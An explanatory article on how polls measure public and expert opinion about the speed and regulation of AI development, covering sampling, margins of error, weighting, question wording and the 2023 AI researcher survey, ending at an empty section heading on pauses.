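# Asking the public what would be best for humanity: survey methods on the speed and regulation of AI development

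## What these surveys ask and how a poll works

Since the mid-2010s, pollsters have asked samples of the public about artificial intelligence (AI), and increasingly about how fast it should advance and what rules should bind the companies that build it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports one such survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute asked 2,000 US adults whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI, meaning AI that clearly exceeds skilled people at most mental work. Sixty-four percent wanted it developed only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never, and 5 percent wanted it "as quickly as possible". The institute concluded that the public's preference for strong oversight gave policymakers and industry leaders "a clear mandate".

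Whether a percentage can support such a strong conclusion depends on which options respondents were given and how the poll uses 2,000 people to represent more than 250 million.

### Who asks, and why the answers matter now

Academic centres run some of these surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, for example, had the research firm SSRS question 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, according to The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. News organisations run many more, including Fox News, CBS News, The Economist and the Associated Press. Polling firms also publish surveys in their own name. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey that asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter regulation against the possible loss of the US lead.

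Some sponsors have a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute argue for caution. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to keep the United States competitive in AI, leans the other way, though its research with Gallup found majorities for government regulation as well as support for American advancement. Industry also commissions polls. The chip designer Arm paid for a survey of nearly 4,000 consumers in several regions and reported in *What people think about AI will surprise you* that more than 60% thought AI would make the world a better place.

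A sponsor's leanings do not make its numbers false, but they can affect which surveys it releases. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the research group updated until January 2024, warns beside several entries that the sponsor's decision to release a survey may depend on its results. A reader may therefore see a competent poll and not know about another that was never released.

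People have paid unusually close attention to these poll results since September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump replied a day later that the country must keep its lead over China and that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman says "pacing" does not mean stopping, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown.

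Meanwhile, lawmakers were arguing over who may write the rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By June, six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, a growing number were already doing so (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

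### Four kinds of question

A slowdown and a licensing law are different proposals, and a poll result about one may be weak evidence of public opinion on the other. It helps to sort the questions into four kinds.

- *Judgments of the present pace.* Is AI moving too fast, too slowly or about right? In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, 71% of Americans answered that it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
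- *Preferences about future pace.* Here the respondent chooses a speed instead of grading one. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.
- *Support for rules.* For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and the option of no regulation always lost.
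- *Choices between whole futures.* The Future of Life Institute's question on superhuman AI belongs here. Someone who answers "never" is choosing a world without the technology, which is a good deal more than a view on this year's speed.

People answer the four kinds of question differently, even within one interview. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,001 voters a series of questions, and AI Impacts lists the results. Of those voters, 72% agreed that "we should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", while 12% wanted it to go faster. A federal agency to regulate the use of AI had the support of 56%. Fewer, 49%, supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and 25% opposed it. A pause is a halt to the development of more powerful AI, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. A campaigner could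 quote the 72% and an opponent could quote the 49% without either misreporting the poll.

### From a web form to regular tracking

The early surveys dealt more with whether people wanted AI than with how fast they wanted it. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 people to fill in an online form accompanying his book *Life 3.0*. They said whether they wanted "general intelligence far beyond human level", who should control it if it came, and which of 12 scenarios for the coming millennia they preferred. Anyone who found the page could take part, so the answers come from people who were interested enough to look.

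A year later, Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI surveyed a sample meant to represent the country. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report the results from 2,000 American adults, whom the firm YouGov surveyed in June 2018. Each respondent read a short definition of AI and five applications chosen at random from a list of 14, which included translation and disease diagnosis. Respondents then said whether they supported or opposed developing AI. Forty-one percent supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know.

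Support was lower for developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Only 31% were in favour and 27% were against, and more people expected the technology to be harmful (34%) than beneficial (26%). Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive". The findings are also now eight years old, and most respondents had never used anything like a modern chatbot.

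Polling on the speed of AI development increased sharply in 2023. In mid-March of that year, the British firm Public First found that 33% of Americans wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gave pollsters a concrete proposal to test, and the table shows six of their attempts, all from the list kept by AI Impacts.

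| Date in 2023 | Pollster | Respondents | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov | 20,810 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a message in favour | 69% | 13% |
| 11 April | YouGov | 1,000 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58% | 23% |
| 14 April | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 | Pause on AI research, after messages for and against | 51% | 25% |
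| 5 June | YouGov | 2,000 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 56% | 20% |
| 21 July | AI Policy Institute / YouGov | 1,001 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| 27 August | YouGov | 1,000 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58% | 19% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents every time, by at least about two to one. Support varied by 20 points over four months, but answers to the question YouGov repeated hardly changed after mid-April. Most of the variation therefore probably came from what pollsters asked and what they showed people first, rather than from changes in opinion.

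Tracking polls ask comparable samples the same questions, in the same words, year after year. Monmouth University asked twice, in 2015 and January 2023, whether people worried about AI as a threat to human existence, and the worried share rose from 44% to 55%. By 2025 and 2026, large polling organizations were regularly asking about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index now has a chapter on public views of AI, *Public Opinion*.

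### From answers to a population figure

A pollster first chooses a population, the group whose opinion the figure will describe. In the surveys above, the population is all US adults, adult citizens, registered voters or likely voters. These groups overlap heavily, and none of them represents humanity as a whole.

Next comes the sample. If the pollster gives every member of the population a known chance of an invitation, the result is a probability sample, and its great merit is that mathematics can then predict how far chance will throw it off. Suppose a share *p* of the population holds some view and the pollster draws *n* people at random. Repeat the poll many times and the results will scatter around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of them will land within 1.96 standard deviations. Hence the usual formula:

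margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

If 1,000 respondents split evenly, *p* is 0.5 and p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025. The square root of that is 0.0158, and 1.96 times 0.0158 is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A poll result of 50% is therefore compatible with a true figure from about 47% to 53%.

Pollsters generally quote the margin for an even split, where it is widest. For a 5% answer from the same 1,000 people, it would be 1.4 points. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 1,000 works about as well for the United States as for Utah. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. A subgroup of 250 people within the poll has a margin of about 6 points, so a headline comparing young Republicans with old ones may rest on much less precise figures than the poll's overall results. The difference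 between two separate polls of 1,000 has a margin of 4.4 points because both polls contribute chance error.

Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so real samples don't match the population. Weighting corrects for this by counting each person from an under-represented group as more than one person. Suppose 40% of a population have degrees but 60% of the sample do, and that 57% of graduates and 29% of everyone else support developing AI. Zhang and Dafoe found these levels of support in 2018 among graduates and people with no more than a high school education. The raw sample would show 46% support. Weighting counts each graduate as 0.67 of a person (40 divided by 60) and each non-graduate as 1.5 (60 divided by 40), which corrects for the excess of graduates and lowers support to 40%.

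In practice pollsters weight on several traits at once. For a poll of about 1,000 registered voters on AI regulation, Fox News weighted by age, race, education and area, with targets taken from census data, voter files and its own election survey. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* lists the Oxford team's raw percentages next to the weighted ones, so readers can see how much weighting changed them. Weighting also reduces precision somewhat, a loss that statisticians measure as the design effect. This is one reason a pollster may report a wider margin of error than the simple formula gives.

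Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the pollster has not measured. This matters most for opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026, summarised in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, drew on a probability panel, but YouGov's panel is opt-in. For the 2018 Oxford survey, YouGov collected 2,387 responses and then matched them down to 2,000 so that the final set resembled the adult population. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of being on such a panel, so the premise of the margin-of-error formula fails. A margin of error for an opt-in poll instead assumes that panel members, once matched and weighted, answer much as other people of the same age, sex and schooling would. That is often close enough to the truth. Tegmark's web survey had no such correction. The formula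 gives a margin of 0.8 points for its 14,866 respondents, but that figure does not measure how far the results are from public opinion, because the respondents chose themselves.

The margin of error also doesn't cover errors that come from the question. Fox News cautions in its method note that question wording and order can influence results. To measure the influence of wording, a pollster needs a split-ballot experiment, which gives different wordings to random halves of one sample. In two YouGov polls from April 2023, support for a six-month pause was 69% when respondents had first read a message in favour of it, and 58% eight days later without that message. The message is the most obvious explanation, but the second poll also had a different sample, a later date and other changes to the questionnaire, and no one can now separate their effects. If YouGov had shown the message to a random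 half of the first sample, only the message and chance could have explained a difference between the halves.

Such experiments sometimes find that wording makes little difference. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe varied whether a statement about careful management named AI, robots or both, and agreement barely changed. These experiments need large samples. With 500 people in each half, chance can easily produce a 6-point gap between two results near 50%, so a pollster who suspects a smaller wording effect has to interview more people.

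## Deciding what "best for humanity" means in a question

To answer "Would slower AI development be best for humanity?", a respondent has to decide who counts as humanity, how far ahead to look, and whether to describe a good outcome, a likely one or a law worth passing. If the pollster leaves those choices open, respondents will make them differently, and the final percentage will combine answers to several questions. A split-ballot experiment can show that two wordings get different answers, but not which wording measures what the pollster wanted to know, because that depends on a decision the pollster makes before writing either one.

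### Whose good, and for how long

"Humanity" can mean everyone alive or everyone who will ever live, and many respondents will probably think first of their own country or family. People do separate these groups when asked. GovAI's *Appendix C*, a statistical appendix to the 2018 Oxford survey, compares how likely Americans thought 13 AI problems were to affect large numbers of people in the United States and around the world. They thought 11 of the 13 were significantly more likely to do so worldwide. The widest gap was for autonomous weapons, at 55% for the United States and 62% for the world. Someone who thinks AI weapons mainly threaten other countries could believe that slower development would be best for humanity but that faster development would be best for their own country.

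Future people complicate the matter further. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example in which causes other than AI carry a 0.1% risk each year of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and building superhuman AI now carries a 10% risk. If all went well, the AI would remove most of the other dangers. Waiting ten years would therefore add about one percentage point of risk from other causes, so the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk from AI below 9%. This calculation counts only catastrophes, and leaves out the loss to a patient whose disease AI might help to cure in five years. A respondent could accept every number in it and still answer "faster" to a question about people alive today.

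The obvious remedy is to name a period in the question, but respondents may pay it little attention. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean answer was 16.2% in one random group, which was given no time limit, and 14.4% in another, whose question added "within the next 100 years". The median was 5% in both groups, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size between the means. The Oxford team got a similar result in 2018 when it asked the public about job creation and job loss, either with no time frame or with one of 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers did not differ significantly. Respondents may have expected much the same over each period, or they may have skimmed past it, so a pollster who cares about the period should test whether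 changing it changes the answers.

### Value judgments, forecasts and policy preferences

A value judgment is about what would be good, a forecast is about what will happen, and a policy preference is about what somebody, usually a government, should do. A question about the "best" speed for AI requires both a value judgment and some forecasting, since the respondent has to guess what each speed would lead to before ranking the results.

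One person can consistently give a different answer to each kind of question. Take an invented respondent, a nurse in Ohio.

| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which speed would be best for humanity, if every country kept to it? (value judgment) | Slower | Safety research needs time |
| What will happen to the speed over the next five years? (forecast) | It will increase | Companies and governments are competing |
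| Should the United States pass a law slowing its own companies? (policy preference) | No | Less careful developers abroad would take the lead |
| Which speed would be best for your family? (value judgment, different beneficiary) | Faster | Her father has Parkinson's disease |

These answers don't contradict each other, but a pollster would count her as a supporter or an opponent of slowing AI depending on which row the poll used.

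AI researchers as a group show the same mixture. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 survey, that 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but only about 35% preferred slower progress. Of those who leaned towards a good outcome, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. These researchers can be hopeful about the future and still want more precautions.

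Some common survey words don't separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved, and 86% of respondents said that AI-assisted false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. They note that they can't tell whether a respondent found a development especially likely or especially disastrous. Polls that ask whether people are "worried" about AI have the same weakness.

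The reported results also have to match the kind of question that respondents answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These are different quantities, because an expert who is certain that 23% of panel members will choose "rapid" hasn't given rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the sentence in its report, according to an update under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

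### The closest model: the 2023 survey of AI researchers

The closest established model for a question about what is good for humanity comes from that 2023 expert survey. In October of that year, AI Impacts emailed the researchers it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. Of 20,066 email addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The team offered each participant $50, after finding in a pilot that payment substantially raised the response rate. It also tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students.

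One of those new questions concerned speed. "What rate of global AI progress over the next five years," it ran, "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future?" A second sentence added: "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random part of the sample, and AI Impacts counts 675 responses to this one:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
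|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

The two slower options total 34.7% and the two faster options 38.4%, so the net slower score (slower minus faster) is −3.7 points. With 675 answers, the margin of error on that difference is about 6.4 points, so the survey doesn't establish that AI researchers leaned either way. It would also be accurate to report that "somewhat slower" was the most popular single answer. The percentages leave out 29 people who chose a sixth option, "other", nearly as many as chose "much slower".

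The wording specifies details that public polls often leave vague: the beneficiary is humanity, the change of speed has a five-year window, and the change is worldwide. The instruction about all projects matters most because it removes the fear that reckless developers would overtake careful ones who slowed down, so respondents can consider speed by itself. However, the answers provide little evidence about views on a slowdown in one country, which is the proposal that a national legislature can enact.

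Other parts of the question are also ambiguous. "Humanity's future" has no end date. "Progress" might mean only more capable systems, or it might include better safety methods, which many people who want to slow work on capabilities would like to speed up. Because the field keeps accelerating, keeping to the "current speed" could mean the same amount of progress each year or the same acceleration. Sixty percent of the survey's respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. A researcher who wanted development to stop had to choose between "much slower" and "other".

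The phrase "make you feel most optimistic" also makes this a kind of conditional forecast, because respondents have to judge at which speed the future would look brightest. The question does not specify how the speed would change. Someone might feel most hopeful about slower progress and still think that no government has the right to impose it, or expect enforcement to do more harm than the AI would. The 34.7% figure therefore does not measure support for regulation.

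### The dispute over the survey

Critics attacked the survey soon after its results came out, mainly over its questions on extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular that some questions told respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build machines that could outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the scenarios didn't explain how extinction would happen or make clear what the AI could do.

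Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is fair for the question on long-run impact, which begins by telling respondents to assume that such machines will exist. It doesn't apply to the speed question, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness applies better to the speed question, which gives no mechanism for speeding up or slowing down.

Critics' other main target was the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to wherever they do the most good, and many of its funders regard AI as a possible threat to human survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that money for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little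 reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents as payment. That reply relies on her own account of her motives. The near-even split on speed is better evidence, because a survey designed to spread alarm would probably not have produced it.

Critics also doubted that the respondents were typical. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and she suspected that junior people answer survey emails more often. She was right about junior people, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average author. But 59% of these highly cited authors gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, close to the 58% of all participants who did. The omission of the ethics conferences is harder to answer, because the results describe only people who publish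 at the six venues.

Grace answers the charge that worried researchers were keener to respond by pointing out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the extinction figure. It's weaker evidence about preferred speed, because none of these checks compares participants' preferences with those of people who didn't take part.

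The answers also date from October 2023, so the "current speed" that respondents judged was that of the year GPT-4 came out. Grace wrote in October 2025 that a fourth survey had taken place in 2024, with results "coming soon". AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites the 2023 survey as the latest in the series.

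### When one line can't hold every future

The researchers' five answers form a proper scale because only one thing changes from each to the next. In August 2025, Denkenberger tried a more ambitious scale, with 21 steps from "Accelerate ASI everywhere" to "Never build AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across most tasks, and ASI is superintelligence.) The 39 votes came from self-selected forum readers and are no evidence of what any wider group thinks, but the scale illustrates a design problem, because at least five things change along it.

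| What changes | Steps on the scale |
|---|---|
| Speed | Subsidise AI and drop regulation (1–6); leave it alone (7); make progress very slow (16) |
| Place | Accelerate everywhere (1–2) or in the United States (3–6); pause globally (18) or in one country (19) |
| Target | Large training runs (11); autonomous code writing (12); AI agents (13) |
| Trigger | Pause if AI speeds up AI research greatly (10), causes a major disaster (14) or brings mass unemployment (17); pause now (18–19) |
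| Permanence | Shut AI down for decades (20); never build AGI (21) |

Arranging the options on a line works when respondents have what political scientists call single-peaked preferences, meaning they like each option less the further it lies from their favourite. Many sensible opinions about AI aren't single-peaked on this line. A person might want no regulation today (step 7) and a pause if unemployment passes 20% (step 17), but dislike nearly everything in between. Denkenberger acknowledged that the order probably couldn't make sense for everyone and suggested that voters "do some averaging". The average of 7 and 17 is 12, a ban on a certain level of autonomous code writing, which this person may oppose.

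Something like this happened in the poll. One commenter who had voted for moderate regulation later noticed that he also liked some of the conditional pauses further along. Another chose "no regulations, no subsidy" but explained that he meant it only as a temporary policy and would favour legal liability for AI harms once AI agents improved.

A second scale in the same post covered personal conduct, with steps such as "Ok to invest in AI companies". Voters seemed more relaxed about people working in AI laboratories than about policies to accelerate AI. A commenter pointed out that "OK to" refers to what is permissible, which may be far from what would be best, and Denkenberger accepted that the wording might explain the difference. Survey writers can make the same mistake if they treat "acceptable", "should" and "best" as interchangeable, because these words express value judgments of different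 strengths.

A pollster can fix this by giving each dimension its own question. One question can ask about speed on a short scale, another can ask what should trigger a pause, and a third can ask whether the pause should go ahead if only one country takes part. If the proposals are too varied for that, respondents can say whether they support or oppose each one. This takes more interview time, and the results are harder to put in a headline.

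### Choosing terms and definitions

Once the pollster knows what the question is about, it needs a name. The Oxford team tested how much the name mattered in 2018 by giving each respondent one of three statements, chosen at random. Center for the Governance of AI lists the wordings and results:

| Statement | Respondents | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is a technology that requires careful management." | 667 | 84.4% |
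| "AI and robots are technologies that require careful management." | 656 | 81.5% |
| "Robots are technologies that require careful management." | 677 | 82.0% |

The largest gap, 2.9 points, is smaller than the roughly 4 points that chance could produce between groups of this size. The terms still meant different things to respondents. In a second experiment, the same survey asked random quarters of the sample which technologies used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Sixty-eight percent said that industrial robots used robotics, but only 40% said that they used AI. Fifty-two percent said that Google Search used automation, and 36% said that it used AI. Despite these differences, respondents agreed about careful management whichever term they saw. Hardly anyone objects to managing a technology carefully, and because more than 80% agreed in every group, a change of term could not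 have raised the figure much. The choice of term could matter much more in a question about slowing or banning the technology.

Those results are a reason to define terms, since people who picture different machines are answering different questions. Definitions matter even more for AI that nobody has built yet, because a phrase such as "high-level machine intelligence" would mean little to most respondents without one. Surveys also define that phrase differently. The Oxford team compared machines with the median human, while AI Impacts uses the phrase for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so readers can't safely compare the two sets of results.

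Definitions make a question longer and can influence the answer. The examples of AI that respondents read in the 2018 survey, for instance, included no weapons, accidents or lost jobs. A definition of superhuman AI that includes a loss of human control can tilt answers against it. Any definition may also lead people to think that what it describes is possible and on its way, which is close to what Dietterich disliked in the expert survey.

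A careful definition does not guarantee that even specialists will understand a question the same way. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others may have been predicting when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible.

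Public polls differ in whether they define AI terms. The Future of Life Institute defined expert-level and superhuman AI for its respondents in 2025, while the AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI, gives no definitions. Leaving a term undefined is reasonable when the aim is to learn how people react to a word they meet in the news. The case for a definition is stronger for a question about whether anyone should build superhuman AI, because without one, respondents could be answering about a better chatbot. The definition should cover what the system can do and leave out what it might cause. Giving the definition to a random half of the sample would show how much it changes the answers.

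### A checklist and a sample question

Before writing a question about what is best for humanity, a pollster should be able to answer these:

- Who benefits: the respondent, the country, everyone alive, or future people too?
- When does the change of speed happen, and over what period should the respondent judge the results?
- Will the published sentence describe a value judgment, a forecast or a policy preference, and did respondents answer that kind of question?
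- Who changes speed, and what should the respondent assume about everyone else?
- Does only one thing vary along the answer scale?
- Can someone who wants development to stop, or who has no opinion, say so?
- Which terms need a definition, and does it describe abilities without mentioning benefits or dangers?
- When test respondents explain the question aloud in their own words, do they describe the one the pollster meant?

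The following adapts the expert survey's question for the public. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

> Some companies are trying to build AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Suppose that any change in the speed of AI development applied equally to every company and country. Which speed over the next five years do you think would turn out best for people around the world over the next 50 years?
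>
> *Much faster than now / Somewhat faster / About the same as now / Somewhat slower / Much slower / No further development / Not sure*
>
> Should governments act to bring about the speed you chose, or should they leave the speed to the companies?
>
> *Governments should act / Leave it to the companies / Not sure*

The second item measures the policy preference separately from the judgment about speed, so nobody has to infer one from the other. In the first item, adding "No further development" gives respondents three cautious options and only two faster ones, which may draw some answers towards caution. This flaw is hard to avoid, but a pollster could test for its effect by omitting that option for a random half of the sample and comparing the shares choosing a faster speed.

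## Asking whether AI is developing too fast

Most published poll questions about speed are far shorter than that sample question. Some ask people to rate the present pace, some ask whether it should speed up or slow down, and some ask about a pause. Nearly all the polls find more people on the cautious side, by margins ranging from 17 to 69 percentage points. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in the answer options.

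### Grading the present pace

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), another 27% called the pace about right. The margin of error is 2.9 points, higher than the 2.1 points given by the formula for a simple random sample of that size, because of the design effect.

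Democrats (76%) were much more likely than Republicans (54%) to answer "too quickly". In May the gap was only 9 points (77% and 68%) in an Economist/YouGov poll that YouGov (2026) describes. Between the two polls, Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea, so some Republicans may have moved towards his position. But the polls drew on different panels, so the change in the gap is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

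Pew Research Center (2026) publishes its exact wording, which is a good model for other surveys. In February 2026 it asked 5,119 respondents, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and offered "too quickly", "too slowly", "at about the right pace" and "not sure". It reversed the order of the first two options for some respondents, so that neither gained from always coming first. Online, a blank line separated "not sure" from the other options, and on the telephone interviewers read it out as "Or are you not sure?"

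Two Economist/YouGov polls, three weeks apart, used different wordings. On 9–11 May 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" They could answer that it was moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly, but not that they were unsure. The later poll asked 1,604 people, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and included "don't know" as an answer.

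In an older poll, the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine. The table compares all five polls. Its last column leaves out people who were unsure.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
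| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported | 65% |

Comparing AIMS with AP-NORC suggests that the "too fast" share rose by 15 points in three years, but the rise is only about 5 points among people with a view. The smaller figure assumes that unsure respondents would have split like everyone else. Even so, the difference shows how much of an apparent trend can come from one extra answer option.

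The Economist/YouGov pair shows the same thing over a period when opinion had little time to change. "Too fast" fell by 6 points and "right pace" by 5 when "don't know" became available. Independents seem to have used the new option most. In YouGov (2026), 59% of them said "too quickly" and 19% "about the right pace", which leaves 22% for the other two answers, compared with 9% for Democrats and 6% for Republicans. Since only 1% of the whole sample said "too slowly", nearly all of these people must have chosen "don't know".

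AP-NORC also differs from Pew and both Economist/YouGov polls in how many people said AI was developing too slowly: 8%, compared with 1% or 2%. Fox News (2026) got a similar figure to AP-NORC, 6%, from 1,005 registered voters in January. Both AP-NORC and Fox describe their results as being about AI in the United States, and naming the country may remind some people of a race with China. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

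The Fox poll asked about the *use* of AI, which 6 in 10 thought was moving too quickly. A customer who resents talking to a company's chatbot could agree with that and have no view on the research behind AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% found AI's development faster than they had expected, 38% about as expected and 8% slower. The 51% includes anyone who was pleasantly surprised by the speed, so it doesn't measure how many people think AI is developing too fast.

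### A scale with an argument at each end

Other pollsters ask what should happen next instead of asking respondents to rate the current pace. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports how 1,000 adults answered such a question in January 2024. Respondents first read that some people want to speed AI up because they expect it to improve lives and make economies richer, while others want to slow it down because it "poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". They then placed themselves on a seven-point scale.

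| 1 (speed up) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (slow down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 4.2% | 10.5% | 28.8% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 24.0% |

Verasight added up the responses on each side of the midpoint and reported 47% for slowing down and 24% for speeding up. Counting only the two points at each end would have given 33% and 14%. The average position is 4.6, just over half a point from the middle, which makes public demand for a slowdown look much weaker. All three summaries are accurate, so anyone who quotes a scale like this should publish the full distribution, as Verasight did.

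The most popular single answer was 4. Some people who chose it may want to keep today's pace. Others may have found both arguments persuasive, or may have had no opinion and no other way to say so. A pollster who wants to know how many people are content with the present speed needs to offer that view as an explicit option.

### Faster or slower, with nothing in between

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of the stated alternatives. The AI Policy Institute used one to ask 1,053 people from web panels, "When it comes to developments in artificial intelligence do you think progress should..." The only options were "be going faster", which 17% chose, and "be going slower", which 83% chose. The stated margin of error is 4.9 percentage points.

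The institute dated the survey 3 May without giving a year, but the year was almost certainly 2024. The institute did not launch until the summer of 2023. The pollster also weighted the sample to the 2020 election, which it would have been unlikely to do in May 2025, when the 2024 results were available.

The institute's 83% majority and AP-NORC's 64% could describe the same opinions. If AP-NORC had removed "about right" and the 27% who chose it had split evenly, "slower" would have risen to about 78%. If they had divided in the same proportions as everyone else, it would have reached 89%. The institute's figure lies between the two. It doesn't show how many people were satisfied with the pace, because the question gave them no way to say so.

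The same survey shows that some of the support in that 83% was shallow. Four questions earlier, respondents had said whether it would be "a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed". 50% agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% weren't sure. At least a third of the sample therefore chose "slower" without agreeing that a stop or a large slowdown would be good. The same people answered both questions in the same survey, so differences in date or sample can't explain the gap. The earlier question is worded much more strongly. It is also double-barrelled, meaning that it covers two things but allows only one answer. Somebody who favoured a big slowdown but opposed a complete stop had to decide which half to answer.

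In that survey, 76% of Republicans agreed with the statement about stopping or slowing AI, compared with 43% of Democrats. By 2026, however, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. Perhaps people trust a technology more when their own party governs it. The party figures each come from a few hundred web panellists, so they are only weak evidence for this explanation.

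### Supporting or opposing a pause

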